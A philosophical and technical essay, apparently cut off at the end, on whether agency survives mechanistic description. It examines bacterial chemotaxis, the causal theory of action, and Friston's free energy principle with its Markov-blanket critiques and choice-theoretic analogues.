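# Do components that minimise free energy decide anything? Agency, mechanism and the scale of description

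## Why does an agent seem to disappear when its parts are examined?

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is a being that has it. In a very wide sense, anything that causes a change acts on the thing it changes, as acid acts on metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry mentions this sense only to set it aside. In the narrower sense, an agent is a system that selects what it does in the light of something like goals and information. A person who crosses the road to buy bread is an agent in this sense, but a stone that rolls across it is not. Many agents also decide, which means they settle on one of several options because of how the options compare.

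Every known agent consists of parts that obey physical laws, and examining those parts closely enough reveals nothing that seems to choose. A neuron fires when its inputs push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold. Agency that is plain in a rough description of a person seems to be missing from an exact description of the person's neurons. This zoom-in problem affects what one should say about the whole agent and about its cells, neurons and proteins, which some scientists now describe in the language of belief and preference.

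### One bacterium, three descriptions

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims by rotating a handful of corkscrew-shaped filaments. While the motors at the base of the filaments turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and the cell travels in a fairly straight line, usually for about a second. When some of the motors switch to clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. The cell cannot steer, but it still tends to end up where there is more galactose (a sugar), because runs that happen to lead towards the sugar last longer than runs that lead away.

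At the molecular level, galactose binds to a carrier protein, and the two together dock on a receptor in the cell's inner membrane. This makes CheA, an enzyme on the inner side of the receptor, less active. Active CheA supplies phosphate to a small protein called CheY, and CheY with phosphate on it drifts to the motors and makes clockwise rotation more likely. More sugar therefore means less phosphate on CheY and fewer tumbles. Over the next few seconds, two other enzymes add or remove small chemical groups on the receptor until CheA returns to its usual activity, so the motors respond to a rise in sugar but stop responding once the level holds steady.

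Biologists describing the whole cell usually say that it compares the current sugar concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago, keeps going if it has risen and tries another direction if it has not. This describes the cell as an agent with a goal (food), information (the comparison) and two options (run or tumble).

The cell also belongs to a colony. In soft agar, a jelly that bacteria can swim through, millions of cells eat the sugar around them. This creates a gradient, with fresh food on the outside, and a ring of bacteria spreads outwards. We can predict the ring's speed from how fast the cells multiply, how fast they eat and how strongly they drift up a gradient, all on average, without tracking any particular cell. At this scale the individual is part of a density, and if anything seems to be heading for food, it is the ring.

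It is debatable whether a bacterium is an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) propose that it is a minimal agent, meaning a unified thing, distinguishable from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. On their view, the bacterium's goal is just to go on existing, and it need not represent that goal to itself. Little in the puzzle depends on accepting this proposal, since the same three descriptions apply to a person, with neurons in place of proteins and a crowd in place of the colony. The bacterium is a useful example because biologists know most of its mechanism.

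### The argument in premises

The zoom-in problem becomes an argument when someone concludes that the agency was never there:

1. The fine description of the bacterium, in terms of molecules, is complete.
2. No options, goals or choices appear in that description.
3. Whatever a complete description omits is not really there.
4. So the bacterium has no options or goals and makes no choices, and it is not an agent.

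Most people with a scientific education will readily accept the first premise, since chemistry and physics leave none of the bacterium's movements unexplained. It seems one could check the second by reading the description. In *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one contributor treats it as common ground that there is "no agency in a physical gears-level description of a system", meaning a description that spells out the mechanism piece by piece. A much more ordinary example shows that the third premise is the first to fail, even though it sounds close to a definition of "complete".

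A litre of air contains roughly 25 thousand million million million molecules. A complete fine description of it would list the position and velocity of each one, and the word "temperature" would appear nowhere on the list. No single molecule has a temperature. To get one, a physicist groups the fine states, putting together all those in which the molecules have the same average energy of motion. The temperature T labels the group, and for motion through space the rule is

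average energy of motion per molecule = (3/2) × k × T,

where k is a fixed number, Boltzmann's constant. This is coarse-graining: a rule that assigns every fine state to one coarse state, with a great many fine states sharing each coarse one. A level of description is a set of states that one gets in this way, together with whatever regularities hold among them. The grouping throws away nearly all the information about the gas, and yet what remains, with the volume and the number of molecules, is enough to give the pressure. Most groupings are not like this. One could sort the states of the air by whether the molecule nearest the door is moving left, and nothing of interest would follow.

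A description can omit something by having no word for it or by leaving open whether it exists. A list of the molecules in air omits temperature only in the first sense, because the list fixes the temperature and anyone who knows the rule can work it out. If "omits" in premise 3 means "has no word for", the premise is false, because it would imply that air has no temperature. If it means "leaves open", premise 3 is plausible, but premise 2 is then true only if the molecular facts leave open whether the bacterium has goals. The absence of the word "goal" from the molecular description doesn't establish that.

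The argument fails as it stands, but it doesn't follow that agency is as unproblematic as temperature. There is an agreed rule for deriving temperature from a system's fine-grained states, but none for deriving options and goals. The person who began the LessWrong discussion suspected circularity here, since grouping and abstracting seem to be things that agents do. Goals also bring in a standard that a system can fail to meet. *E. coli* swims towards D-fucose, a near-copy of galactose that it can't use as food. This is naturally called a mistake at the level of the cell, but at the level of molecules a compound has bound to a protein that fits it, and nothing has gone wrong. An average energy involves no such standard, so any rule for deriving goals from molecules will have to account for mistakes, which the rule for temperature does not.

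### Nagel, Velleman and the standard theory

Philosophers first met the problem in the human case. In *The View from Nowhere*, Thomas Nagel (1986) observed that the doing of an act "seems to disappear when we think of the world objectively". He saw no room for it among neural impulses, chemical reactions and the movements of bone and muscle. He thought that adding sensations, perceptions and feelings would not help, because these too are only things that happen. Nagel saw the problem as broader than free will, and wrote that the question of what action is arises even for the activity of a spider. He concluded that action is a basic category, both mental and physical, that cannot be reduced to anything else, rather than that nobody acts.

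This threatens the standard causal theory of action, whose modern form goes back to Donald Davidson's work of 1963. The theory holds that an action is a bodily movement with the right sort of cause. Suppose a woman wants to cool the room and believes that opening the window will cool it. Her desire and belief together cause her arm to move, and they explain why the movement was reasonable from her point of view. The movement is therefore an action, provided that the desire and belief cause it in the right way. Davidson showed why this condition is needed by imagining a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement, but he has not done anything. Advocates of the theory have tried for decades to define "the right way" without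 relying on a further notion of the agent's control, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the theory's most persistent problem.

The standard theory is attractive because it explains action entirely through events and states that cause other events, which makes action as much a part of nature as digestion. David Velleman, in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), objected that this leaves out the agent. Robert Wallace's *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental* starts from a phrase for this problem, "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". Velleman's evidence was that people can disown the very attitudes that move them. Someone may say, for example, that an outburst was their resentment speaking. The resentment caused the words, as the standard theory requires, yet the speaker seems not to have taken part. Velleman therefore looked for a state that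 nobody can disown while still acting, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. On his account, the agent takes part when that desire adds to the motivation for an action, because the desire plays the role that people attribute to the agent.

Alfred Mele, a defender of the standard theory, replied that this cannot be literally right, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. He also thought that the resentful speaker does take part, though defectively, so the agent's role is reduced but does not disappear. Mele seems right about the speaker, since an outburst is something a person does in a way that a sneeze is not. This answers Velleman's worry, which concerned action at its fullest, but not Nagel's more general one.

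Jennifer Hornsby's *Agency and Actions* (2004) raises that general worry about the standard theory itself, and about Michael Bratman's attempt to supplement it with policies about which desires to treat as reasons. She argues that the standard theory is not about agency at all, however many mental states one adds to it. Someone who decides against a chocolate and keeps her hand where it is, or who lets the telephone ring because she doesn't want to talk, does something intentionally and for reasons, but there is no movement for the reasons to cause. Hornsby's companion paper, *Agency and Alienation* (2004), describes two ways of arriving at the problem. Nagel arrived at it by standing so far back that people became part of a stream of events. David Hume had arrived at it in 1748 by looking inside the body, where he found muscles, nerves and "animal spirits", and concluded that we have power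 only over the spirits, not over our limbs. We lose sight of the bacterium in the same two ways, when we look at its proteins and when we look at the spreading ring.

Hornsby then imagines Jane, who receives a full account of the electrical and chemical events behind an arm movement, but with no reference to any organism. Jane understands how the arm comes to rise but can't find anybody raising it. Hornsby concludes that no combination of such states and events could amount to someone's doing something. The case doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because Jane's account left out the organism from the start. A truly complete account of the molecules would include those of the skin and skull, from which she could work out that there was a body and where it ended. The case does show that a person can know every link in the causal chain and still lack the concepts needed to pick out an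 action. This fits well with a suggestion by John Bishop and Randolph Clarke, reported by Wallace, that the idea of an agent's causing something may be impossible to derive from ideas about events, even though nothing beyond events is there.

Reductive accounts explain how events in a mind add up to an ability, such as the ability to decide. Wallace adds that they must also explain why the ability belongs to the agent, which they tend to skip. In the bacterium, the enzymes and motors explain how the ability to climb a gradient arises, but not why it belongs to the cell rather than to the receptors and motors alone or to the colony.

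### Which premise to give up

Some philosophers deny that the fine description is complete. Agent-causal theorists hold that an agent is a lasting thing whose power to cause does not reduce to events within it, and that this power is part of nature. Nagel's basic category places him in this group, as does Hornsby's view, although she grants that neuroscience can explain how limbs move and denies only that it thereby explains what people do. An old objection to the stronger version is that the agent exists before, during and after the action, so its existence cannot explain why the action happened when it did. In the bacterium, the level of CheY with phosphate attached helps to explain when the motors switch, and there is no sign that a further cause is needed. Some scientists reject completeness on different grounds, arguing that a coarse description captures causes that the fine one misses.

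Others hold that goals and choices do appear in the fine description. This is easiest to defend when that description covers mental events, some of which may simply be choices, and much harder when it covers proteins.

The largest group holds that something can be real even if a complete description omits it. This group includes reductionists, who take agency to be nothing more than the right arrangement of causes, and those who treat agency as a pattern that shows up only in a coarse description. It also includes, for a different reason, philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard, who hold that agency makes sense only from the practical standpoint of someone working out what to do. Critics of this last view object that it doesn't explain how anyone controls anything in a world where events account for every movement.

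It is also possible to accept all three premises and the conclusion, but this is hard to accept because the same reasoning eliminates temperature and the person making the argument. Denying premise 3 looks like the best option, since it requires no change to physics and everyone has to say something similar about temperature anyway. Its defenders must still say which coarse-graining yields an agent, and why that one.

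### Do the parts decide, and can the whole decide if they do not?

The zoom-in problem combines two separate questions: whether the parts of an agent, such as a receptor cluster or a neuron, decide anything, and how the whole can decide if they do not. Whether the parts decide does not determine whether the whole does. A whole can have a property that its parts lack, as air has a temperature although a single molecule does not. It can also lack a property that its parts have, as a traffic jam makes no decisions although every driver in it has made some.

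For most of the subject's history, nobody described a protein or a neuron in terms that suggested a decision, so there was little need to ask whether the parts decide anything. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle changed that. It holds, roughly, that anything which keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as though it were guessing at the causes of what reaches it and acting to make its guesses come out right. The theory sets no lower limit on size, so it covers cells and their parts, and its users speak of beliefs and preferences at every scale. If those words keep their ordinary meaning when applied to a neuron, premise 2 is false and the close view included agency all along. They may instead be names for terms in an equation, in which case a neuron described this way decides no more than one described only in chemical terms.

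## What does the free energy principle say about a component?

The argument for the free energy principle starts from an equation of motion with no beliefs or preferences in it and introduces the vocabulary of inference a few steps later. Understanding what it means for a neuron to "believe" something requires following the argument to that point. Friston has published several versions of the argument since 2013. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, begin by asking what things must do if they exist. They compare the answer to the principle of least action in mechanics, which lets one calculate a ball's flight only after specifying the ball and the forces on it. They accept that the free energy principle, taken as mathematics, is not falsifiable, though a particular model built with it can be false.

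### From noisy motion to a boundary

Let x stand for the complete state of a system at one moment. For a bacterium in its medium, x would include every concentration and position inside the cell and around it. The state changes according to

rate of change of x = f(x) + noise.

Here f, the flow, gives the direction and speed at which each state would change without the noise. The noise stands for whatever happens too fast to follow, such as the jostling of water molecules.

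The better-known version of the argument then assumes that the system has reached a steady state, in which the probability p(x) of finding it in any given state stays constant even though the system keeps changing. Every state then has a surprisal, −ln p(x), which is large when the state is improbable. One part of the flow moves the system towards more probable states, where surprisal is lower, and offsets the noise that keeps scattering it. The other part, the solenoidal flow, circulates among states of equal probability.

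With a single variable there is no circulation. Let x be the distance of a protein's concentration from its usual level, and let f(x) = −kx, so that the cell breaks down any surplus and makes up any shortfall. If the noise has strength 2Γ, the steady state is a bell curve with variance Γ/k, and the surprisal is kx²/2Γ plus a constant. Multiplying the slope of that surprisal by −Γ gives −kx, the original flow. The concentration therefore "descends its surprisal", but this description adds nothing to the chemistry. Friston and colleagues describe the principle as "so simple that it is (almost) tautological", which fits this step because a system at steady state tends to return to its usual states, and those are by definition the ones with low surprisal.

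A component also needs an edge. Friston divides the state of the system into four groups, according to what each group responds to directly:

| Group | Responds directly to | In *E. coli* | In vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| External (h, for hidden) | external, sensory, active | sugar around the cell | position of an object |
| Sensory (s) | external, sensory, active | receptors with sugar bound | activity of the retina |
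| Active (a) | sensory, active, internal | the motors | muscles that turn the eye |
| Internal (m) | sensory, active, internal | CheA and CheY | activity of the visual cortex |

External and internal states do not act on each other directly. The sensory and active states between them make up the blanket, b. It is a Markov blanket, in the sense that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the term, if

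p(h, m | b) = p(h | b) × p(m | b).

Once the blanket's state is known, the inside carries no further information about the outside. Suppose someone in a windowless room learns about the weather only from a thermometer display. Her guesses will match the weather fairly well, but anyone who can read the display learns nothing more about the weather by asking her.

### How an inside comes to encode an outside

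Each blanket state b has a most likely internal state, m\*(b), and a probability distribution over external states, p(h | b). If m\* is different for every blanket state, then it identifies the blanket state and, through it, the distribution over external states. This gives a map from the most likely internal state to a distribution over external states. Suppose that in the bacterium CheA activity is usually low when the receptor is bound, and that the medium is rich in food 80 per cent of the time when the receptor is bound. The map then pairs low CheA activity with an 80 per cent probability of a rich medium.

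Here Friston introduces the language of inference, calling the paired distribution a Bayesian belief, q(h), which the internal state "encodes". Up to this point, the distribution has been a statistical fact about which internal states occur with which external states. The mathematics does not settle whether it is also a belief in any fuller sense.

Variational free energy measures how well a belief q fits a model p and an observation. With h for the hidden state and s for the sensory state,

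F = E_q[ln q(h) − ln p(h, s)] = KL(q || p(h | s)) − ln p(s).

E_q means an average weighted by q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p(h | s), the belief that Bayes' rule would give. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than the surprisal −ln p(s). *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) points out that F is not a physical free energy, although its name comes from an analogy with physics.

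Take a cell whose medium is either rich or poor, with a prior probability of 0.5 for each. A receptor is bound with probability 0.8 in rich medium and 0.2 in poor medium. Overall, then, it is bound half the time, and a bound receptor has a surprisal of −ln 0.5 = 0.693. With the receptor bound, Bayes' rule gives rich medium a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The free energy of various beliefs is:

| q(rich) | Divergence from Bayes' rule | Free energy F |
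|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.832 | 1.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.95 | 0.094 | 0.787 |

The belief q(rich) = 0.8 has the lowest free energy, which equals the surprisal. Overconfidence costs something too, as the last row shows.

F also equals the divergence of q from the prior plus the average surprisal of the observation under q. These terms are usually called complexity and inaccuracy. Moving q from 0.5 to 0.8 raises complexity from 0 to 0.193 but lowers inaccuracy from 0.916 to 0.500, so F falls from 0.916 to 0.693.

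Changing the belief cannot bring F below 0.693 here. In general, once the belief is the best available, F can fall further only if the observation changes, and the active states can change it. Suppose the cell nearly always lives in rich medium, so that the prior for rich is 0.9. A bound receptor then has a surprisal of 0.301, and an unbound one 1.347. If the receptor is unbound, even the best belief leaves F at 1.347, but the cell can lower F to 0.301 by swimming until the receptor binds. This gives the theory something like a preference. In the steady-state version, p describes the system's own long-run statistics, so saying that the cell "expects" rich medium just means that it is usually found there.

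The central result follows from the definition of the map, which assigns q(h) = p(h | b) to the most likely internal state. The divergence is therefore zero, so F equals the surprisal, and the most likely internal state has the lowest free energy possible for that blanket state. The same holds for the active states if they carry no information about the outside beyond what the sensory states carry.

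The result applies to a component's most likely internal state, which may differ from its actual state. In a large object, the noise mostly averages out and the difference is small. A receptor cluster or a short stretch of membrane is much noisier, so its actual state can often be far from the most likely one.

### Blankets within blankets

None of these steps involves life, brains or size, and researchers have used the principle to argue that neurons, synapses, bacteria and plants perform inference. Friston and colleagues add that the equation of motion holds at any timescale. For the details, they cite an earlier treatment that uses the renormalisation group, a technique physicists use to repeatedly merge small units into larger ones and work out the laws that the larger ones obey.

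The repetition works because anything outside a component interacts with it only through its blanket. A coarser description can therefore leave out the component's interior and keep a few slowly changing averages of its blanket states. The averages from many components become the x of a new equation of motion, and one can again divide x into external, sensory, active and internal states. Some of the small components then belong to the interior of a larger thing and others to its blanket. Proteins make up a cell in this way, and cells make up an organ. The free energy argument applies in the same form at each level where the conditions hold.

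That repetition is a proposal about how to describe nested systems. One of two ways to support it is to simulate small units and see whether they organise into larger ones. Palacios and colleagues did this in 2020 and obtained a hierarchy. But they built free energy minimisation into the simulation, so their result shows what such units can do, not whether ordinary matter behaves like them.

The other is to look for blankets in data. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes an algorithm that takes recordings of many small elements and labels each element, moment by moment, as part of an object's inside, its boundary or its surroundings. It also fits a simple law to the behaviour of the whole object, and favours the labelling that makes the overall dynamics simplest. Because the labels can change, the algorithm can follow objects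 that exchange matter with their surroundings, as flames and organisms do. It correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a standard chaotic system called the Lorenz attractor, and a simulated cell.

This comes close to the rule that the zoom-in problem seemed to call for, one that picks out a single coarse-graining from the many possible. But it picks out objects in general, not just agents. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the algorithm to a cup, and the blanket is the cup's surface. Its equations also show that the algorithm sets every direct influence between inside and outside to zero before processing any data, so it can find the best place to draw a blanket but cannot show that one exists. Beck and Ramstead themselves write that a blanket indicates only a possible way of dividing a system in two. They also classify objects purely by the statistics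 of their boundaries, so a component would remain the same type of object if its interior were replaced with a quite different mechanism, as long as its boundary behaved as before.

### Does a physical boundary guarantee the independence?

The argument uses two conditions that are easy to confuse. The first is sparse coupling, which means that inside and outside causally affect each other only through the blanket. The second is the conditional independence in the formula above, which is a fact about probabilities. Early presentations treated the second as a consequence of the first, which would mean that every cell with a membrane had a Markov blanket.

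Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither condition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has four variables, one of each kind, with no direct influence between the external and internal ones. All the other influences are equally strong. In the steady state, the external and internal variables are still correlated given the values of the sensory and active ones, with a correlation of about 0.15 when calculated from the published figures. In another example, the external and internal variables influence each other directly, at exactly the strength that cancels this correlation.

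Biehl and colleagues found another error in the 2013 version of the argument. In that version, the actual internal state determines the belief q, and the conclusion is that q must equal the Bayesian answer. They constructed systems for which no suitable q exists, and others for which one exists but can be arbitrarily far from the Bayesian answer. Later versions avoid these counterexamples by using the most likely internal state, as in the derivation above. But the most likely internal state, m\*(b), depends only on the blanket, so it can't carry any information about the outside that the blanket lacks. It is then unclear why the belief should be attributed to a component's interior when its surface already determines it.

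Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of these observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. They restricted its scope to cases where sparse coupling and conditional independence hold together. They then worked out a form of flow that ensures both, in which the circulating part does not link the active and internal states with the sensory and external ones. This fairly answers the charge that the principle is invalid, but it leaves open how many real systems meet both conditions.

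Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, took up that question for the simplest systems they could find, in which every influence is weak and proportional to its cause. To a first approximation the independence holds. At the next level of accuracy, what remains of the dependence between inside and outside is proportional to

(effect of s on outside × effect of s on inside) + (effect of a on outside × effect of a on inside).

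The reason is that when a sensory state acts on both sides of the blanket, its earlier values leave traces on both, and those values cannot be recovered from its present one. Inside and outside therefore share information that the blanket's present state does not contain. At this level of accuracy, this extra shared information disappears if influence runs one way round a loop, from outside to sensory to internal to active states and out again. *E. coli* is close to this arrangement. However, the derivation that Aguilera and colleagues examined also requires that the circulating flow not link the four groups of states with one another. In these systems, that means every influence between groups must be matched by an equal one in return, and a one-way loop has no return influences. They concluded that only a narrow range of systems meets both requirements, and that living things are poor candidates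 because their interactions with their surroundings are usually asymmetric.

Another of their objections would apply even to a system with a perfect blanket. The derivation links free energy to the system's average motion over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state, but its motion on any one occasion depends on its history. In their simulations of small systems, the most likely external state drifted away from the course that the free energy gradient predicts, even with very little noise. They compare this to evolution. A population's actions may, on average, maximise the number of genes it passes on, but this is little help in predicting what one animal will do next. Friston's later papers claim only that the inference appears on average, which is safer but makes the principle less informative about a single neuron on a single occasion.

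Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agreed that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket. For systems whose steady state is a bell curve, they derived the exact conditions under which it does, and they argued that large systems meet these conditions easily. The leftover dependence is a sum of products, each pairing a circulating link with a statistical one. If most variables interact only with near neighbours, both lists of links are mostly zeros, and in long lists the nonzero entries rarely coincide, so most of the products are zero. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) makes the stronger claim that blankets are rare in small systems but that the probability of finding one approaches one as a system grows.

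The argument from size is plausible for a tissue whose cells touch only their neighbours. But it assumes that most pairs of variables are statistically independent given the rest, which is much of what it was meant to show. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that whether this assumption is fair depends on what real systems are like, and they call for checks on realistic models.

Heins then joined some of the critics for such a check in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022). They first examined two Lorenz systems joined through one variable each. Friston and others had earlier found a blanket there, but only after approximating the system's statistics by a bell curve. The team simulated ten million trajectories without that approximation and found that the two interiors clearly depended on each other, even given the linking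 variables. They then studied networks of six on–off units whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. When each pair of linked units influenced each other equally, the network settled into equilibrium and had a perfect blanket. With unequal influences it stayed out of equilibrium, and the further out it was, the larger the leftover dependence tended to be. That is awkward for a theory of life, because living cells stay out of equilibrium. With only six variables, though, these examples do not test the claim about large systems.

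### Whole histories in place of single moments

If the problem is that the blanket's present state does not reveal its past, one remedy is to include the past. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) reformulates the argument in terms of paths, where a path is the whole course that a set of variables takes over a period. It drops the assumption of a steady state. A path is probable if little noise is needed to produce it, and the most probable path is the one that the flow would produce without noise.

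Conditional independence is now much easier to obtain. Given the full history of the blanket, we can treat the inside and the outside as two separate systems that the blanket drives, so what happens in one gives no further information about the other. This requires that the noise in different variables be independent, and that no variable respond directly to both the inside and the outside. If both sides directly influenced the same blanket variable, they would be dependent given its history, because a strong influence from one side would be evidence of a weak influence from the other. The division of the blanket into sensory and active states rules this out. The rest of the derivation is the same, except that the most likely internal path replaces the most likely internal state.

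Supporters of the principle now accept much of what the critics showed about steady states. Beck and Ramstead write that systems with the causal structure of a blanket do not generally have steady states with the matching independence, but that the path version does guarantee blankets. This settles the dispute over independence for any component whose causal links have the required form.

Other parts of the argument are less secure. The map from internal paths to beliefs requires different blanket histories to go with different internal paths. Friston and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, supported by the observation that maps between spaces of paths typically have that property. They then define a "particle", their word for a thing, as something whose most likely internal paths encode a distribution over external paths. Under that definition, the theorem that particles minimise free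 energy is secure, but someone still has to show that a particular neuron or organelle is a particle. The belief is also now about whole external histories given whole blanket histories, which is quite different from the simple picture of a cell that uses its receptors to guess what the medium is like now.

### A test on chemical spots

Most of this dispute has been about equations and very small systems. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) tested the conditional independence in a system that looks more like a population of organisms. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that spread across a surface. One, the activator, makes more of itself by consuming the other, which flows in at a steady rate. Under the right conditions, the activator forms round spots that grow, divide, compete for the other chemical and die.

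Pearson simulated the spots on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, where a spot's radius is about 20 points. Pearson used the average concentration of activator in a spot's core as the internal state, the average in a ring just outside the spot as the external state, and the flux, the net amount of each chemical that crosses the spot's edge, as the blanket. The main run produced 96,315 observations of spots. The test measured how much information the internal and external states share, in units called nats. Zero would mean that the blanket screened them from each other completely.

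Without conditioning on a blanket, the inside and outside shared 0.075 nats of information. Conditioning on the flux raised this to 0.130 nats, an increase of 73 per cent, because flux depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. If one knows that two numbers differ by three, learning either gives the other, even if they were unrelated to begin with. When Pearson conditioned instead on the concentrations at the edge, the shared information was 0.061 nats, about a fifth lower than without conditioning. Crowding and the age, size and shape of the spots did not account for the dependence.

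A thick boundary screened the inside from the outside much better. For this test Pearson measured the outside in a shell beyond a band of surrounding fluid. With the flux alone as the blanket, inside and outside shared 0.173 nats of information. When the blanket also included a band about one spot-radius wide, they shared at most 0.005. But when Pearson drew circles of the same size where there was no spot, a band of 16 points screened them as well as a band of 24 screened the spots. Nearly all of the screening therefore comes from the way chemicals spread, so it does little to distinguish a spot from an empty patch of the same fluid.

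Pearson sets out the test's limits. It uses averages in place of the full state, and it looks at single moments, so it does not address the path version. The simulated chemistry has no noise, whereas Friston's equations assume some. The test is also a model of chemicals, not a measurement on living cells. Still, it counts against the idea that a component's visible edge is automatically its Markov blanket. The variables that screen the inside of a cell from the outside may include much of the surrounding fluid.

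Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, treating the outside concentration as the hidden state and the flux as the observation. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose as a spot approached division, fell when the spot divided, then began to rise again in the daughters. This free energy followed almost the same curve as a much cruder quantity, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile of all spots. The equations governing the chemicals contain neither the core average nor the flux, and the calculation would be the same whether or not a spot inferred anything.

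## Is minimising free energy the same as choosing?

Some models in economics and psychology describe a person making a decision as minimising a free energy, and Friston's theory describes a neuron in the same words. Together they suggest a short argument that the parts of an agent make decisions:

1. A person who chooses minimises a free energy.
2. A neuron minimises a free energy.
3. So a neuron chooses.

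The argument is invalid as it stands. A cooling cup of tea follows roughly the same exponential curve as a decaying radioactive sample, but the tea isn't radioactive. The conclusion needs a stronger first premise, that anything which minimises a free energy chooses. The phrase "a free energy" also refers to a different quantity in each premise. However, the two quantities are closely related, and their formulas coincide in simple cases, so the stronger premise is worth testing properly.

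### Three quantities with one name

Thermodynamic free energy is the oldest of the three. It equals energy minus temperature times entropy, F = E − TS, and gives the most work anyone could extract from a system at constant temperature and volume. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) illustrates this with a box of gas. If all the molecules move to the left, they can drive a turbine, but if they move randomly, only part of the same energy is usable.

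The free energy of choice comes from work on people and animals that lack the time to find the best option. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the example of an antelope that must pick a direction in which to flee. By the time it had considered every route, the predator would have eaten it. Their chooser starts with probabilities p₀ for the options, which reflect habit or experience, and deliberates until it reaches new probabilities p. The best p is the one that maximises

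average utility − (1/β) × KL(p || p₀).

Utility measures how good an option is for the chooser. The second term is the cost of deliberating, and a larger β makes deliberation cheaper. Ortega and Braun derive this cost from three postulates: it depends only on probabilities, it is higher for less probable outcomes, and it comes to the same total whether the chooser deliberates in one step or several. Narrowing four equally likely escape routes to one therefore costs exactly twice as much as narrowing two to one. With its sign reversed, the whole expression is a free energy. The best p gives each option x a probability proportional to

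p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)).

As β grows, the probability that the chooser takes the best option approaches 1. At β = 0 the chooser follows habit, and when β is very negative it reliably takes the worst option.

Variational free energy, the measure of a belief's misfit in Friston's theory, compares with these two as follows:

| | Thermodynamic | Variational | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probabilities describe | how often physical states occur | a belief about hidden causes | which option the chooser takes |
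| Role of energy | physical energy | −ln of the joint probability of cause and observation | utility with its sign reversed |
| Role of temperature | physical temperature | none (fixed at 1) | cost of deliberation, 1/β |
| The minimum is | the Boltzmann distribution | the answer from Bayes' rule | the choice rule above |

Gottwald and Braun group the thermodynamic and choice versions of free energy together, because both trade the average of some quantity against uncertainty. They treat variational free energy separately, as a measure of error that is smallest at the answer given by Bayes' rule. Rewriting an energy as the logarithm of a probability turns either form into the other. But Gottwald and Braun call the two "inherently distinct", because the rewriting does not explain why a system described by probabilities should have an energy or a temperature.

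A living cell illustrates the difference between thermodynamic and variational free energy. A bacterium that swims towards sugar may lower its variational free energy, but it burns fuel to do so. If its thermodynamic free energy reached its minimum, the bacterium would be dead. Friston has nevertheless argued that the two quantities coincide, partly because any change in a belief requires a physical change and so uses energy. Piekarski, in *Incorporating (variational) free energy models into mechanisms*, accepts this premise but rejects the argument.

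An example from Ortega and Braun helps to show that fixing information can require energy without the two being the same quantity. Confining a single gas molecule to one half of a box fixes one bit and takes work of at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A train that may face north or south also stores one bit, but turning it round takes vastly more work, so the amount of information alone does not determine the energy required.

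### A molecule and a chooser with the same odds

Suppose a molecule can take two shapes, and the second has more energy than the first by exactly kT, one unit of thermal energy. At equilibrium, the probability of each shape is proportional to e^(−E/kT). The molecule is therefore in the lower-energy shape with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731.

Now suppose a hurried shopper picks between two cakes. She has no habit that favours either, her utilities for them are 1 and 0, and her β is 1. Her probability of picking the better cake is

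e / (e + 1) = 0.731.

The match extends to probabilities that neither system actually has:

| Probability of the lower-energy shape or better cake | Molecule's free energy (in units of kT) | Shopper's utility minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.193 | 0.500 |
| 0.731 | −0.313 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | −0.225 | 0.532 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.307 |

In every row, the shopper's figure is 0.307 minus the molecule's, so minimising one is the same mathematical problem as maximising the other. Variational free energy fits the same pattern. If an observer starts with two equally probable hypotheses, and the evidence is e (about 2.72) times as probable under the first, Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of 0.731.

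The argument therefore fails whichever free energy it uses. If everything that minimises a free energy makes choices, then the molecule chooses its shape, and a bent coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time chooses how it lands. If the utility of heads is about 0.405 higher than that of tails and β is 1, the choice rule gives heads a probability of 60 per cent. One can work backwards to suitable utilities from any probabilities, as long as none is zero. Gottwald and Braun acknowledge that a notion of utility this weak can explain any behaviour. They also point out that these models apply equally to a person reacting to a stimulus, a cell keeping itself stable and a particle trapped by a physical force.

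One could accept all this and still say that molecules choose in a very thin sense. Gottwald and Braun use "decision" broadly, for any variable between perception and action that the environment does not directly supply, which is fine as a technical usage. But bent coins also choose in this sense, so the claim that a neuron does has no bearing on whether it decides in the fuller sense, by comparing options.

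### What does the shopper have that the molecule lacks?

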